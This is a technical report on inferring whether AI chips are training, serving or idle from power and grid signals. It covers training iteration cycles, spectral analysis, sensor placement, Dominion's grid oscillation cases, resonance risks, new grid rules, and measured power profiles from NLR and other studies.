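# Identifying AI workload types from power and heat signatures

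## How computing work shows up in electricity and heat

A computer's demand for electricity rises and falls with the work it is doing, so a power trace, which is a record of electrical power or current over time, carries some information about that work. The practical question for AI is how much an outsider with no access to the software can learn from the power trace of a building full of AI chips. The chips might be training a model, which means running it on data and repeatedly updating its weights, the numbers that make up the model. They might be doing inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs without updating its weights. They might be hosting agent experimentation, in which AI agents write code, launch small training runs and evaluations, and wait for results. Or they might be doing work unrelated to AI.

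Grid operators want to identify AI workloads because they have to keep supply and demand in balance, and a large training run can change demand by tens of megawatts within a second. People who design rules for AI development want to check from outside whether those rules are followed. They call the party that runs the computers the "operator" and the outside party that checks what the computers do the "verifier". Temperature is a second source of information about a workload, because nearly all the electricity a chip draws leaves it as heat. But metal and coolant warm up slowly, so a temperature record lags behind the power trace and shows less detail.

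### One training iteration

Most large AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many multiplications in parallel. NVIDIA's H100, a common GPU, has a power limit of 700 W and draws about 100 W when idle, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). How much it draws between those values depends on the bottleneck, which is whatever limits the speed of the work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 GPUs and sorts its operations by bottleneck. Compute-bound operations keep the arithmetic units busy and run up against the chip's power limit. Memory-bound operations are limited by how fast data arrives from the chip's memory, and communication-bound operations by how fast it arrives from other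 machines. Both usually draw less power than the limit allows.

Training repeats a cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the stages of an iteration. It begins with the forward pass, in which every GPU computes the model's predictions for its own small share of the data. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the model to compute a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Both passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, so the GPU runs close to its power limit.

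Each GPU has now processed different data and holds a different gradient, so the GPUs have to combine their gradients before going on. A communication step called the all-reduce sums or averages the gradients over the network and leaves every GPU with the same result. The arithmetic units do little work during this step, and power can drop close to the idle level. Each GPU then uses the shared gradient to update its copy of the weights. This optimizer update takes a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic. No GPU can begin the next forward pass early, because all of them need the same new weights. The job also pauses occasionally to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model on disk, and power dips then too.

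Published figures for the depth of the dip differ. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a rack power supply that absorbs such swings, gives an 80% fall within milliseconds for an H100, so a job on 50,000 GPUs might alternate between 35 MW and 7 MW. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, use an average fall of 30% in their model of training power. Both figures can be right, because the dip becomes shallower when engineers overlap more of the communication with computation. Choukse and colleagues note, however, that most jobs keep a significant pause. The cycle nearly vanishes on a single GPU, which has no other GPUs to synchronize with. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured a ripple of a few watts on a draw of about 370 W.

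The iteration cadence is how often a run repeats its cycle. Choukse and colleagues put it between about once a second and once every tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. Ko and Zhu set the cadence in their model between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second, following grid-monitoring reports of oscillations near one cycle per second.

### Serving a finished model

A language model serves a request in two stages. In prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens (short pieces of text) in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to load the model's weights and stored results for the earlier tokens from memory again. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill is therefore compute-bound and draws high power for a short time, while decode is memory-bound and draws less power for longer.

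Measurements on data-center hardware show prefill drawing more power than decode. In *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026), prefill took NVIDIA's older A100 to its 400 W limit once prompts were long enough to fill the arithmetic units. *AIMeter* (2025) tested its monitoring tool on a model with 7 billion weights and recorded a prefill peak nearly 90 W above decode. But *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found about the same average power in both stages on two small GPUs, one in a laptop and one on an embedded board. Memory traffic also uses power, and on those GPUs it offset the power saved by idle arithmetic units. A verifier therefore cannot assume that prefill draws more power than decode on hardware that nobody has measured.

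The timing of changes in power draw is a more promising way to tell training from inference than the amount of power drawn. A busy inference server handles many requests together, adding and dropping some at every step. Prefill bursts occur whenever users send prompts, and the work in each decode step changes with the mix of requests. Kimpson and colleagues model the resulting power draw as noise over a broad range of frequencies, with no regular cycle. They note an exception for offline jobs that run a large fixed set of prompts through a model, such as bulk evaluations, whose power draw may repeat almost as regularly as that of training.

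### How thousands of chips add up

The GPUs in one training job compute and pause together, so their power draw rises and falls together. If each of N chips swings by 300 W, the total swings by N times 300 W. When chips work independently, power draw rises on some while it falls on others, and most of the changes cancel. The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the total grows in proportion to N, and its standard deviation, the typical size of a fluctuation, grows only as the square root of N. With 100 times as many chips, a synchronized swing is 100 times larger, while an independent fluctuation is 10 times larger.

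Ko and Zhu assume that computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle. As an example based on their figures, suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips draws 100 MW at its peak, or 1 kW per chip. Each iteration lasts one second, computing takes up 65% of it, and power falls by 30% during synchronization. The cluster then draws 100 MW for 0.65 seconds and 70 MW for 0.35 seconds, a 30 MW swing every second around an average of 89.5 MW. If the same chips ran the same cycle but each started at its own random moment, the average would stay at 89.5 MW, and the typical fluctuation around it would shrink to about 45 kW, or 0.05% of the total.

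Real sites lie somewhere between these extremes. Ardestani and colleagues link the site-wide swing to a single pretraining job occupying a considerable majority of the GPUs. Even then, the racks are out of step by milliseconds, which smooths the edges of a one-second cycle but does not remove it. Inference servers are not fully independent, since they share the same users and get busier at the same times of day. These shared changes in load take hours, so they are easy to distinguish from a cycle that repeats every second.

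### Spectra and sampling

Against time, the trace in the example looks like a row of rectangular blocks. A spectrum presents the same data by frequency. It treats the trace as a sum of sine waves and gives the strength of each, with frequency in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. For a rectangular cycle with a swing of ΔP and a fraction d of its time at the upper level, the wave at n times the cadence has the amplitude

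A(n) = (2ΔP / πn) × |sin(πnd)|

With ΔP = 30 MW and d = 0.65, this gives 17 MW at 1 Hz, 7.7 MW at 2 Hz and 1 MW at 3 Hz. Each appears in the spectrum as a spectral line, a narrow peak produced by regular activity. Irregular activity spreads over many frequencies and slightly raises the whole noise floor. A weak but steady rhythm can therefore stand out in the spectrum even when it isn't visible in the trace.

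The spectral line is never perfectly sharp, because iterations vary in length. A five-minute recording can separate frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart, but by Kimpson and colleagues' formula, a random variation of 10% from one iteration to the next makes a 1 Hz line about 0.06 Hz wide. Slow or overheating hardware also shifts the frequency over minutes and hours, because every GPU waits for the slowest one. In the production run that Choukse and colleagues recorded, most of the power fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

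To detect a repeating power pattern, a meter's sampling rate, the number of readings per second, must be more than twice the pattern's frequency, so that the readings capture both the high and the low half of each cycle. At lower rates, the pattern appears at the wrong frequency. A 0.9 Hz cycle sampled once a second, for instance, looks like a 0.1 Hz cycle. Averaging can also hide the pattern. Many meters report the mean over some interval, and if that interval is exactly one second, the cluster in the example reads a constant 89.5 MW, even though its power still swings by 30 MW. A meter that reports energy every quarter of an hour, as for billing, gives total consumption but no information about individual iterations.

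### Where a sensor can sit

Power reaches a GPU through a chain of equipment, and a sensor can measure it at any point. At the Meta site Ardestani and colleagues describe, the grid feeds main switchboards of around 3 MW each. These feed smaller switchboards, then panels of up to 197.5 kW, and then racks with 36 GPUs each. A sensor higher in the chain measures the combined power of more equipment. Of the 3 MW at a main switchboard, Meta's planners set aside 2.7 MW for computing and 300 kW for mechanical systems, mainly cooling, whose demand varies with the weather.

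Fast changes in a GPU's power also disappear by the time power is measured for the whole facility. A single GPU can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the alternating current. The review *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that changes at the facility level take roughly 50 milliseconds. A one-second training cycle is easily slow enough to show up at that level, but most of the separate operations inside one iteration are too fast.

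At the other end of the scale, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an experiment in which a current probe, a sensor clamped around a supply cable, took nearly 200,000 readings a second from one GPU.

| Position | What it covers | Typical speed | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip (telemetry: built-in sensors that the chip's software reports) | One GPU | A reading every 1 to 100 ms; the reliable counters are at the slow end | The operator, whose software passes on the readings |
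| Supply cable (current probe) | One GPU | Up to hundreds of thousands of readings per second or more | The verifier can own the probe; the operator runs the chip |
| Rack power supply | Dozens of GPUs | At Meta, a one-second running average, logged every few seconds | The operator |
| Facility meter | A whole data center or a large part of it | About 10 readings per second in current proposals | The verifier can own the meter; the operator controls everything behind it, including any batteries |
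| Grid sensor | A region with many customers | Tens of readings per second | The utility or grid operator |

The last column matters as much as the speed. Telemetry is cheap and already in place, but it reaches the verifier through a machine owned by the party being inspected. The verifier's own probe or meter avoids that problem, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering. Grid sensors need no access to the site. The utility Dominion found a cycle of about 0.40 Hz in a year of grid sensor recordings and at first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

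### Limits on training and how to check them

The interest in telling training from inference comes largely from proposals to limit training. An early and detailed one is Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Shavit starts from the worry that governments may one day want to restrict the development of dangerous models, while rivals would break the rules if they expected to get away with it. The paper takes nuclear inspections as its precedent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and since 1970 states have relied on international inspectors to check which. In Shavit's design, chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would compare these, rather than power readings, with the operator's records of its training runs. The paper also notes that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one use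 the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A power trace might therefore reveal that training is going on, but not what the model is for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to show that known chips are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size. The operator declares what its chips have been doing, the verifier confirms as much of that as possible, and the hours that remain unconfirmed must be too few for a forbidden run. Inference would be permitted, so the verifier needs a way to recognize it, preferably without exposing code or weights.

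Two rates measure how well any such method works: the detection rate, which is the share of training it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other work it wrongly flags as training. Both depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent alarms. A verifier who judges every five-minute stretch separately makes 288 judgments a day, so at a false-alarm rate of 1% an honest site would trigger about three alarms daily.

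Scher and Thiergart list several "speculative differences" in how training and inference might look from outside, some of which involve power. In training, many GPUs may change their activity at the same moment, such as when a run starts or saves a checkpoint. Meta reported power fluctuations of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1. Training and inference may also keep the GPUs' arithmetic units busy to different degrees, with inference moving between prefill, which keeps them busier, and decode. Power draw could be used to estimate how busy the units are, but Scher and Thiergart were unsure how accurate the estimate would be, especially if an operator were trying to mislead observers.

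They did not expect these differences to remain reliable against such an operator. They thought the operator could probably fake the synchronized changes easily, with little loss of performance, by changing how the work is spread over machines and time. Faking the level of chip activity might add about 20% to the cost of training, which they thought a state could afford. They were more hopeful about having inspectors first record the signatures of permitted work on the operator's own chips and later look for departures, instead of relying on a classifier that has learned from examples of training and inference elsewhere.

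Scher and Thiergart predicted all this but ran no experiments of their own. Experiments in 2026 only partly supported the prediction. Kimpson, summarizing two of them, reports that detection stayed high against most disguises but fell against some that were new to the classifiers.

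## Training oscillations seen from the power grid

Operators noticed power swings from large training runs before researchers tested detectors on them. In 2024 Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts across a data center during the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. Meta already knew the cause because it ran both the chips and the job, but an outsider with only a power meter would have had to infer it.

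The size of the swings is plausible. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates that 100,000 H100s dropping together from full power to idle would cut demand on the grid by 66.7 MW. The chips' own power use would fall by 60 MW. The drop in grid demand is larger because about a tenth of the electricity is lost as heat in the equipment between the grid and the chips.

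### From the chip to the grid

The iteration cadence reaches the grid almost intact, even though server power supplies delay changes in load and a whole facility needs roughly 50 milliseconds to change its draw. If the change is a straight ramp lasting τ seconds, it multiplies the amplitude of a wave with frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

With τ = 0.05, a 1 Hz wave keeps 99.6% of its amplitude and a 7 Hz wave keeps 81%, while a 20 Hz wave disappears. The grid therefore carries the training cadence and its first few multiples.

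Utilities record such oscillations with phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that typically report voltage and current 30 or 60 times a second. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of these readings using simulations and tests on a commercial unit in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. PMUs work well between about 0.1 and 2 Hz, which covers most training cadences. At higher frequencies, their internal filters can make an oscillation look smaller than it is. Recording the raw electrical waveform avoids this problem but produces far more data.

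### Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle

The most detailed public record of a training site comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025 an outage left a single transmission line supplying an area with many data centers. Power on that line swung by 10 to 15 MW and set off overload alarms. Dominion's staff suspected an unstable grid because they had seen equipment controllers behave abnormally after earlier outages weakened the network. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, explain how the utility found the real cause.

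They first compared the line's spectrum before and after the outage and found new peaks at 0.40 Hz and its multiples. The oscillation was mainly in active power, which does useful work, rather than reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing any. They then compared the oscillation's strength on the surrounding lines. It was strong on one of the two feeds to a 100 MW data center and absent from the other, whose load had temporarily moved to the first feed that month.

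The oscillations were about as strong on the supply line as on the data center's feed, so strength alone could not show where they started. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at the phase difference between power and voltage, which matched what they would expect if the data center was the source.

A 24-hour recording then showed that the outage had not caused the oscillation. The data center's spectrum did not change when the line failed, and the same oscillation had been present earlier in the day. It had happened to die down just before the outage, so comparing short stretches before and after made the outage look like the cause. The outage had only concentrated the oscillation on one line. Beyond the next large substation, the oscillation divided among several transformers and lines, and the generators at the nearest power plant showed no relevant response. A sensor on the right line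 could therefore detect the oscillation easily, while one deeper in the network might barely register it.

Mishra and colleagues went on to examine about a year of recordings, going back to the site's first connection in June 2024. The cadence had changed several times:

- From mid-June to early September 2024, the main frequency was 0.7 Hz, or one cycle every 1.4 seconds. This pattern never returned.
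- The 0.40 Hz cycle appeared almost a year after the site opened.
- The most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds. In December 2024 its peaks drifted continuously, while in 2025 they stayed put.

Each pattern lasted at least several days. A later Dominion paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), identifies the site as an AI training load and attributes such changes to new schedules, new training configurations and new ways of dividing the work among chips. A verifier who measured the site's oscillation frequency once could not expect it to stay the same for a year.

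The later paper also introduces a method that finds the changes automatically. It computes a spectrum for each one-minute window and condenses the spectra into a few numbers that capture most of the variation. It then places a boundary wherever splitting the record improves the statistical fit enough to justify the added complexity. In a three-hour recording from July 2025, the method marked the start and end of all five bursts of an intermittent process that reached 7 Hz and added no false boundaries in the quiet stretches. The method does not identify what the chips were doing in each segment.

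### Oscillations caused by power equipment

Data centers can also oscillate because of their electrical equipment. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) investigated a 14.7 to 14.8 Hz oscillation that lasted about two hours and made the voltage flicker at several Dominion substations. It followed the shutdown of four hydroelectric units in the area and stopped shortly after a change to the setting of a voltage-regulating device. Reactive power dominated this time, and the measurements pointed to two substations that serve data centers.

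Dominion's archive held several similar episodes. Before each one, a weaker oscillation between 10 and 11 Hz took longer and longer to die away after small disturbances. Once it stopped dying away, the system jumped to a sustained oscillation at the higher frequency. Mishra and colleagues suspected the data center's uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which switch servers to batteries when the grid supply fails. The utility did not own this equipment and could not inspect its settings. The owner of the data center, which was not an AI training load, confirmed that the input stage of the UPSs was responsible.

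The same recordings contain a pattern that is easy to mistake for training. The voltage dropped sharply once a second, and the drops grew larger for about ten seconds of every minute. This produced spectral lines at 1 Hz and its multiples, where a training run might also produce them. Mishra and colleagues thought the duty cycle of a data center, its regular alternation between high and low load, could explain the pattern, but they did not establish a source. The precise one-second spacing fits training poorly, because training iterations vary in length.

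Server power supplies caused oscillations at a Meta data center. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* dates the case to 2017 and describes components at 49 and 71 Hz, produced by the power supplies interacting with the facility's electrical network. Shah, in *Data Center Power System Architectures and Modeling Considerations*, dates it to 2018 and describes one 11 Hz oscillation. The frequencies agree, because an 11 Hz oscillation in the strength of a 60 Hz wave produces components at 60 − 11 = 49 Hz and 60 + 11 = 71 Hz. Shah adds that the problem ended in 2020 and that Meta now has equipment specifications to prevent a repeat.

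A slow rhythm and an equipment oscillation can also occur together. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists a data center in the Midwestern United States where disturbances at 1 Hz repeatedly set off a response near 11 Hz. An observer who looked only at the 11 Hz response would miss the 1 Hz disturbances that triggered it.

### What a spectral line can establish

A spectral line is evidence that something repeats regularly. Dominion used its sensors to trace the 0.40 Hz cycle to one feed of one data center without the customer's help, but finding out what was happening inside a building was harder. The UPS case was settled only when the owner confirmed it, and neither paper on the training site derives the label "AI training" from the spectrum.

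Dominion's two cases suggest two ways to distinguish a workload cycle from an equipment fault. The workload cycle was mainly in active power and continued unchanged when a nearby line failed. The UPS oscillation was mainly in reactive power and depended heavily on the state of the grid. But this compares only two sites, and neither test would rule out another load that cycles on a regular schedule.

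Frequency alone is even weaker evidence. In 2019 a steam turbine in Florida caused a 0.25 Hz oscillation, which is within the range that training runs produce. It lasted 18 minutes and measured 200 MW at the source and 50 MW in New England. A verifier who saw only the New England recording could have mistaken a power plant fault for a training run.

Asking the customer is the obvious remedy, and Dominion's engineers found such conversations valuable but impractical for every site. A verifier checking compliance with a limit on training would also be relying on the party under inspection for the answer.

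### Resonance with the grid

Grid operators worry about the frequency of a power swing as well as its size. Generators are heavy rotating machines connected by transmission lines, and groups of them in different regions can swing against each other like weights joined by a spring. Each pattern of swinging, called a mode, has a natural frequency, which is usually between 0.1 and 0.7 Hz for modes between regions. A load whose power draw varies at that frequency can cause resonance, in which the load adds energy on every cycle and the oscillation grows until damping removes energy as fast as the load supplies it.

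*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* models two regions joined by a line. Suppose a training load swings with amplitude P at frequency f, and the mode has natural frequency f₀ and damping ratio ζ. From the paper's equations, the amplitude of the power swing on the connecting line is

P_line = B × P × f₀² / √((f₀² − f²)² + (2ζf₀f)²)

The factor B depends on how the rotating machines' energy is divided between the regions. When f equals f₀, the expression reduces to BP / (2ζ), so halving the damping ζ doubles the swing.

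The paper applies its equations to a standard test model of the New England grid, with f₀ = 0.6 Hz and B = 0.639. A job on 100,000 H100s that spends 80% of each iteration computing has an amplitude of 24.9 MW at its main frequency. With light damping (ζ = 0.03), one iteration every 1.67 seconds would match the resonant frequency and produce a swing of about 265 MW on the connecting line. Slowing the job to one iteration every 2.5 seconds, the same rate as Dominion's 0.40 Hz cycle, would reduce the swing to about 29 MW.

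At resonance, the test grid could accept at most 66,900 GPUs in one such job while keeping its frequency within 0.05 Hz of normal. The paper proposes that grid operators check the planned iteration time before a job starts and request a different one if necessary. This check would also help a verifier, because the training operator would have to disclose the job's size and iteration time in advance.

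Ko and Zhu simulated larger models of the western and northeastern North American grids. Oscillations could grow stronger when the loads fluctuated within a narrow band of frequencies, when individual sites were larger, or when sites were spread over more of the grid. The risk may also be changing as the grid changes. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), modes that used to lie near 0.5 to 0.8 Hz are moving toward 0.1 to 0.3 Hz, where slower workload patterns have most of their energy. Dominion's site most often cycled at 0.2 Hz, which is within that range. However, the examples of resonance with training loads in this section come from models, and the 0.40 Hz cycle that Dominion measured did not disturb nearby generators.

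### Sudden disconnections

Some of the largest disturbances from data centers have been disconnections rather than oscillations. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led data centers to move about 1,500 MW of load to backup power. On July 22, 2026, nearly 3,900 MW left the grid after another routine disturbance, according to PJM (2026), which operates the regional grid that includes Virginia. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history.

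In these events, protective equipment switches the servers to batteries and generators when voltage dips. Demand drops suddenly, with no repeating cycle, and this can happen whatever the servers are computing. Of 32 Texas events of at least 100 MW since January 2023, 28 involved cryptocurrency mining. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* also points out that a cut in workload and a switch to backup power can look identical from the grid. A sudden drop is therefore poor evidence that a training run has stopped.

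### What the new rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued a Level 3 alert on large computing loads in May 2026. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that the alert names AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations on the grid. Under the alert, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, planners must work out which parts of the grid are at risk, and grid operators must instruct large computing sites on their power use. The alert also sets a minimum standard for the models that planners use to simulate data centers. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that the models' parameters come from equipment manufacturers and a questionnaire, and that the alert specifies no field measurements to verify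 the models. These parameters describe how a site's equipment should react to a fault, and a verifier could not use them to identify a workload.

In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC's board adopted the first of them on October 26. In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

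One of NERC's standards covers grid connection, studies and modeling data. It draws on a standard that requires power plant owners to compare their models with measurements from a test or a real disturbance. If data centers get the same duty, the recordings will cover particular disturbances and might capture a few training iterations by chance, but they would not provide continuous monitoring.

PJM's proposal covers computing loads of 50 MW or more and would take effect on January 16, 2027. It would require sites to stay connected through specified disturbances in voltage and frequency. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM plans to develop ramp-rate requirements later, which would limit how quickly a site can change its demand. The connection requirement tests power equipment, so proof of compliance would not show whether a site was training a model.

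Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, has a rule that matches the training signature much more closely. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that the rule caps the oscillating part of a site's active power at 10 MW from 0.1 to 5 Hz and at 2.5 MW for higher frequencies up to 55 Hz. Both caps apply to each 0.1 Hz step of the spectrum. If the 10 MW cap applies to the amplitude of each spectral line, a job like the one in the New England example would reach it at about 40,000 H100s. Checking compliance requires measurements fast enough to reveal how often training iterations repeat, and a verifier with access to them could look for the kind of cycle that Dominion found.

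But the limit also gives operators a reason to install equipment that flattens the swings. Reducing maintenance costs is another reason. The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) describes batteries, generators and cooling systems that malfunction or wear out early because of rapid changes in load. An operator could therefore weaken the training signature without intending to hide a run.

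## Measured power profiles of training, serving, idle and agent workloads

Grid recordings show how a site's power changes but rarely include a record of what its computers were doing. Researchers can get both by running known programs on their own machines and logging the power. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory in Colorado, did this for several kinds of generative AI.

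For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on NLR's Kestrel supercomputer. They logged power 5 or 10 times a second, fast enough to show the iteration cadence of most training runs. NLR released the traces in March 2026 as its *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*.

Each of the machines, or nodes, has four H100 GPUs and two CPUs (general-purpose processors), which together can draw up to 3.52 kW. The readings come from sensors in these chips, so they leave out fans, network equipment and losses in the power supplies. The team tested three AI models:

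- They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, on 2 to 16 nodes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. The method they used, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.
- They trained Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator with about 865 million weights, on 1 to 16 nodes.
- They ran inference with Llama 3 70B on a single node, both as a bulk job and as a stream of requests.

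| Workload | Power per node | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.42 kW | Almost constant |
| Training and fine-tuning, averaged over both models | About 2.5 kW | Rapid fluctuations with longer lulls |
| Image model training on 16 nodes | From about 0.75 to 3 kW | Wide swings, especially during evaluation |
| Bulk inference | Up to about 2.8 kW | A fast rise, then level or falling; over in 10 to 85 seconds |
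| Serving a steady stream of requests | About 2.8 kW from 25 requests per second | Mostly level, with sudden drops |

The average of about 2.5 kW per busy node comes from the paper's simulation of a 10 MW data center, which reuses the measured traces. It is the site's total power minus the power of the idle nodes, divided by the number of busy nodes. The same calculation for a simulated inference site gives about 2.8 kW.

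In these tests, nodes drew more power serving a model than training one. That may not hold for a well-tuned training run. The fine-tuning job gave each GPU only one example at a time and kept part of its data in the slower memory attached to the CPUs, and both choices probably left the GPUs waiting. But the result means a verifier can't identify training by high average power. Only the idle nodes could be identified by power level alone, at 12% of the maximum.

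### Training and fine-tuning

The fine-tuning runs spent about three minutes loading the model and data. After that, power fluctuated quickly as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data. With 16 nodes, the average run spent about 15 minutes updating weights and stopped for five evaluations, one every 48 iterations. These reported figures imply roughly four seconds per iteration, or 0.25 Hz. The same estimate for two nodes gives about ten seconds, or 0.1 Hz. Both rates are within the range that Choukse and colleagues gave for production training, but the same job on the same hardware iterated considerably faster when it ran on more nodes.

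Average power and its standard deviation both grew in proportion to the number of nodes, as expected for synchronized machines. If the nodes had been independent, going from 2 to 16 would have multiplied the standard deviation by about 2.8 instead of 8. This scaling can't be attributed to the iteration cycle alone, because the standard deviation covers the whole session, including startup and evaluations, which also happen on all the nodes at once. The 16 nodes also hold only 64 GPUs, so the results provide little direct evidence about a run on 100,000.

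Training the image model produced wider power swings, between about 12 kW and 48 kW on 16 nodes. The swings were most noticeable during evaluations, when the half-trained model generates sample images to test its quality. Generating images doesn't update the weights, so some of the largest swings in a trace labeled "training" came from work that is much closer to inference.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger set of traces, from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs on several generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The main fine-tuning runs used four GPUs each, with power recorded every 100 milliseconds, and their traces show nested cycles. Each forward pass causes a short period of high power, and the backward pass that follows is longer and more variable. Many jobs repeat this pair several times, adding up the gradients, before they update the weights. Checkpoints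 add a slower cycle, in which power drops close to the level of an idle GPU.

These deep checkpoint dips might help to distinguish training from a busy inference server, which doesn't drop to idle between requests, but a quiet server does. When Wang and colleagues sent requests sparsely or in bursts, the GPUs ran out of work between them. The gap between low and high power grew from about 20 W to 1,100 W, and the steepest changes in power became about twenty times steeper. The arrival pattern of requests affected the shape of the serving trace more than any other factor they tested.

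### Serving one request, then many

When a prompt reaches an idle server, prefill pushes the GPU to 80–90% of its power limit. Decode then holds it at about 40–60% until the answer is complete. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports these figures from measurements of seven language models on A100 and H100 servers. At one request every four seconds, individual requests are easy to pick out in the power traces because power jumps when a request arrives, holds steady during decode and drops when the answer ends.

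At higher request rates, the peaks and plateaus overlap. Servers add new requests to the group already in progress, a practice called continuous batching, so one user's prefill runs alongside other users' decode and the power depends on the mix. Wilkins and colleagues predicted the power fairly well from the number of active requests and how much that number had just changed. A rise usually means that the server is processing a new prompt.

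Beyond a certain load, extra requests barely change the power. On the NLR node, power leveled off near 2.8 kW. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a server with two of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. As the load rose from 1 to 16 requests per second, output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens per second, while GPU power rose only from 662 W to 802 W. A power reading can therefore show that a server is busy without showing how many people it is serving.

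Wilkins and colleagues used their measurements to build a generator that produces realistic power traces for data centers that don't exist yet. It works in four steps:

1. For each combination of model, GPU type and server setup, the generator sorts measured power readings into 8 to 12 operating states, from idle to full load. Each state z has an average power μ(z) and a spread σ(z).
2. A simple simulation turns a list of request times and lengths into the number of active requests at each moment.
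3. A neural network predicts the sequence of states from that number and its changes.
4. The generator draws each power reading from a normal distribution with mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z), then adds up the servers.

For most setups with conventional models, the total energy of the generated traces was within 5% of the measured value, and the pattern over time matched closely. For two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, energy was off by about 11% and the traces missed much of the pattern over time. This is because the choice of subnetwork changes the power draw and can't be predicted from the number of requests. A verifier trying to predict the power profile of honest serving would face the same problem.

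### Serving at the scale of a site

Wilkins and colleagues then simulated a day at a site with 240 servers, using a record of real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud. A single server's power swung across almost the whole range from idle to its limit. Its standard deviation was 58% of its average, compared with 13% for the whole site. If the servers had been independent, the site's figure would have been about 4%. The daily cycle of demand probably explains most of the difference. The site's load peaked at only 19% above its average and never changed by more than 0.11 MW in 15 minutes.

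Microsoft had already found this contrast between servers and sites in production. In *POLCA*, its researchers Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) proposed adding more GPU servers to inference clusters than the power supply could run at full power all at once, and briefly slowing the servers if power came too close to the limit. A later version, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), explains why this suits inference better than training. Training clusters peaked within about 3% of the power set aside for them, while inference clusters left about 21% unused.

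Training and inference differed even more clearly in how fast their power changed. Within two seconds, a training cluster's power could change by up to 37.5% of its supply capacity, compared with 9% for inference. Individual inference servers also had sharp prefill peaks, but these came at different times and canceled out. Patel and colleagues read the power of whole rows of racks only once every two seconds, which is too slow to measure the frequency of a one-second cycle but was enough to show how large the swings were.

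Training had the higher average power in Microsoft's clusters but the lower in NLR's simulations, so the difference in average power depends on the hardware and software. The difference in fast power swings should carry over better between sites because it comes from synchronization.

A daily cycle in power demand is weak evidence of whether a site runs training or inference. In NLR's simulated inference site, demand rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., and was lower on weekends. The simulated training site also had a daily cycle, because it was based on a data center where many researchers submit jobs during the day. When 80% of the nodes were in use on average, both sites spent much of their time near their maximum and the daily pattern faded. A single training run that lasts for weeks should have no daily cycle of its own, but a fully booked inference site also lacks one.

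### When serving resembles training

Some companies now run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs so that long prompts don't delay other users' answers. Neither group then shows the mix of the two phases that makes ordinary serving recognizable. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) describes the decode GPUs' power as flat and limited by memory speed. The prefill GPUs do large matrix multiplications almost all the time, much as in the forward pass of training.

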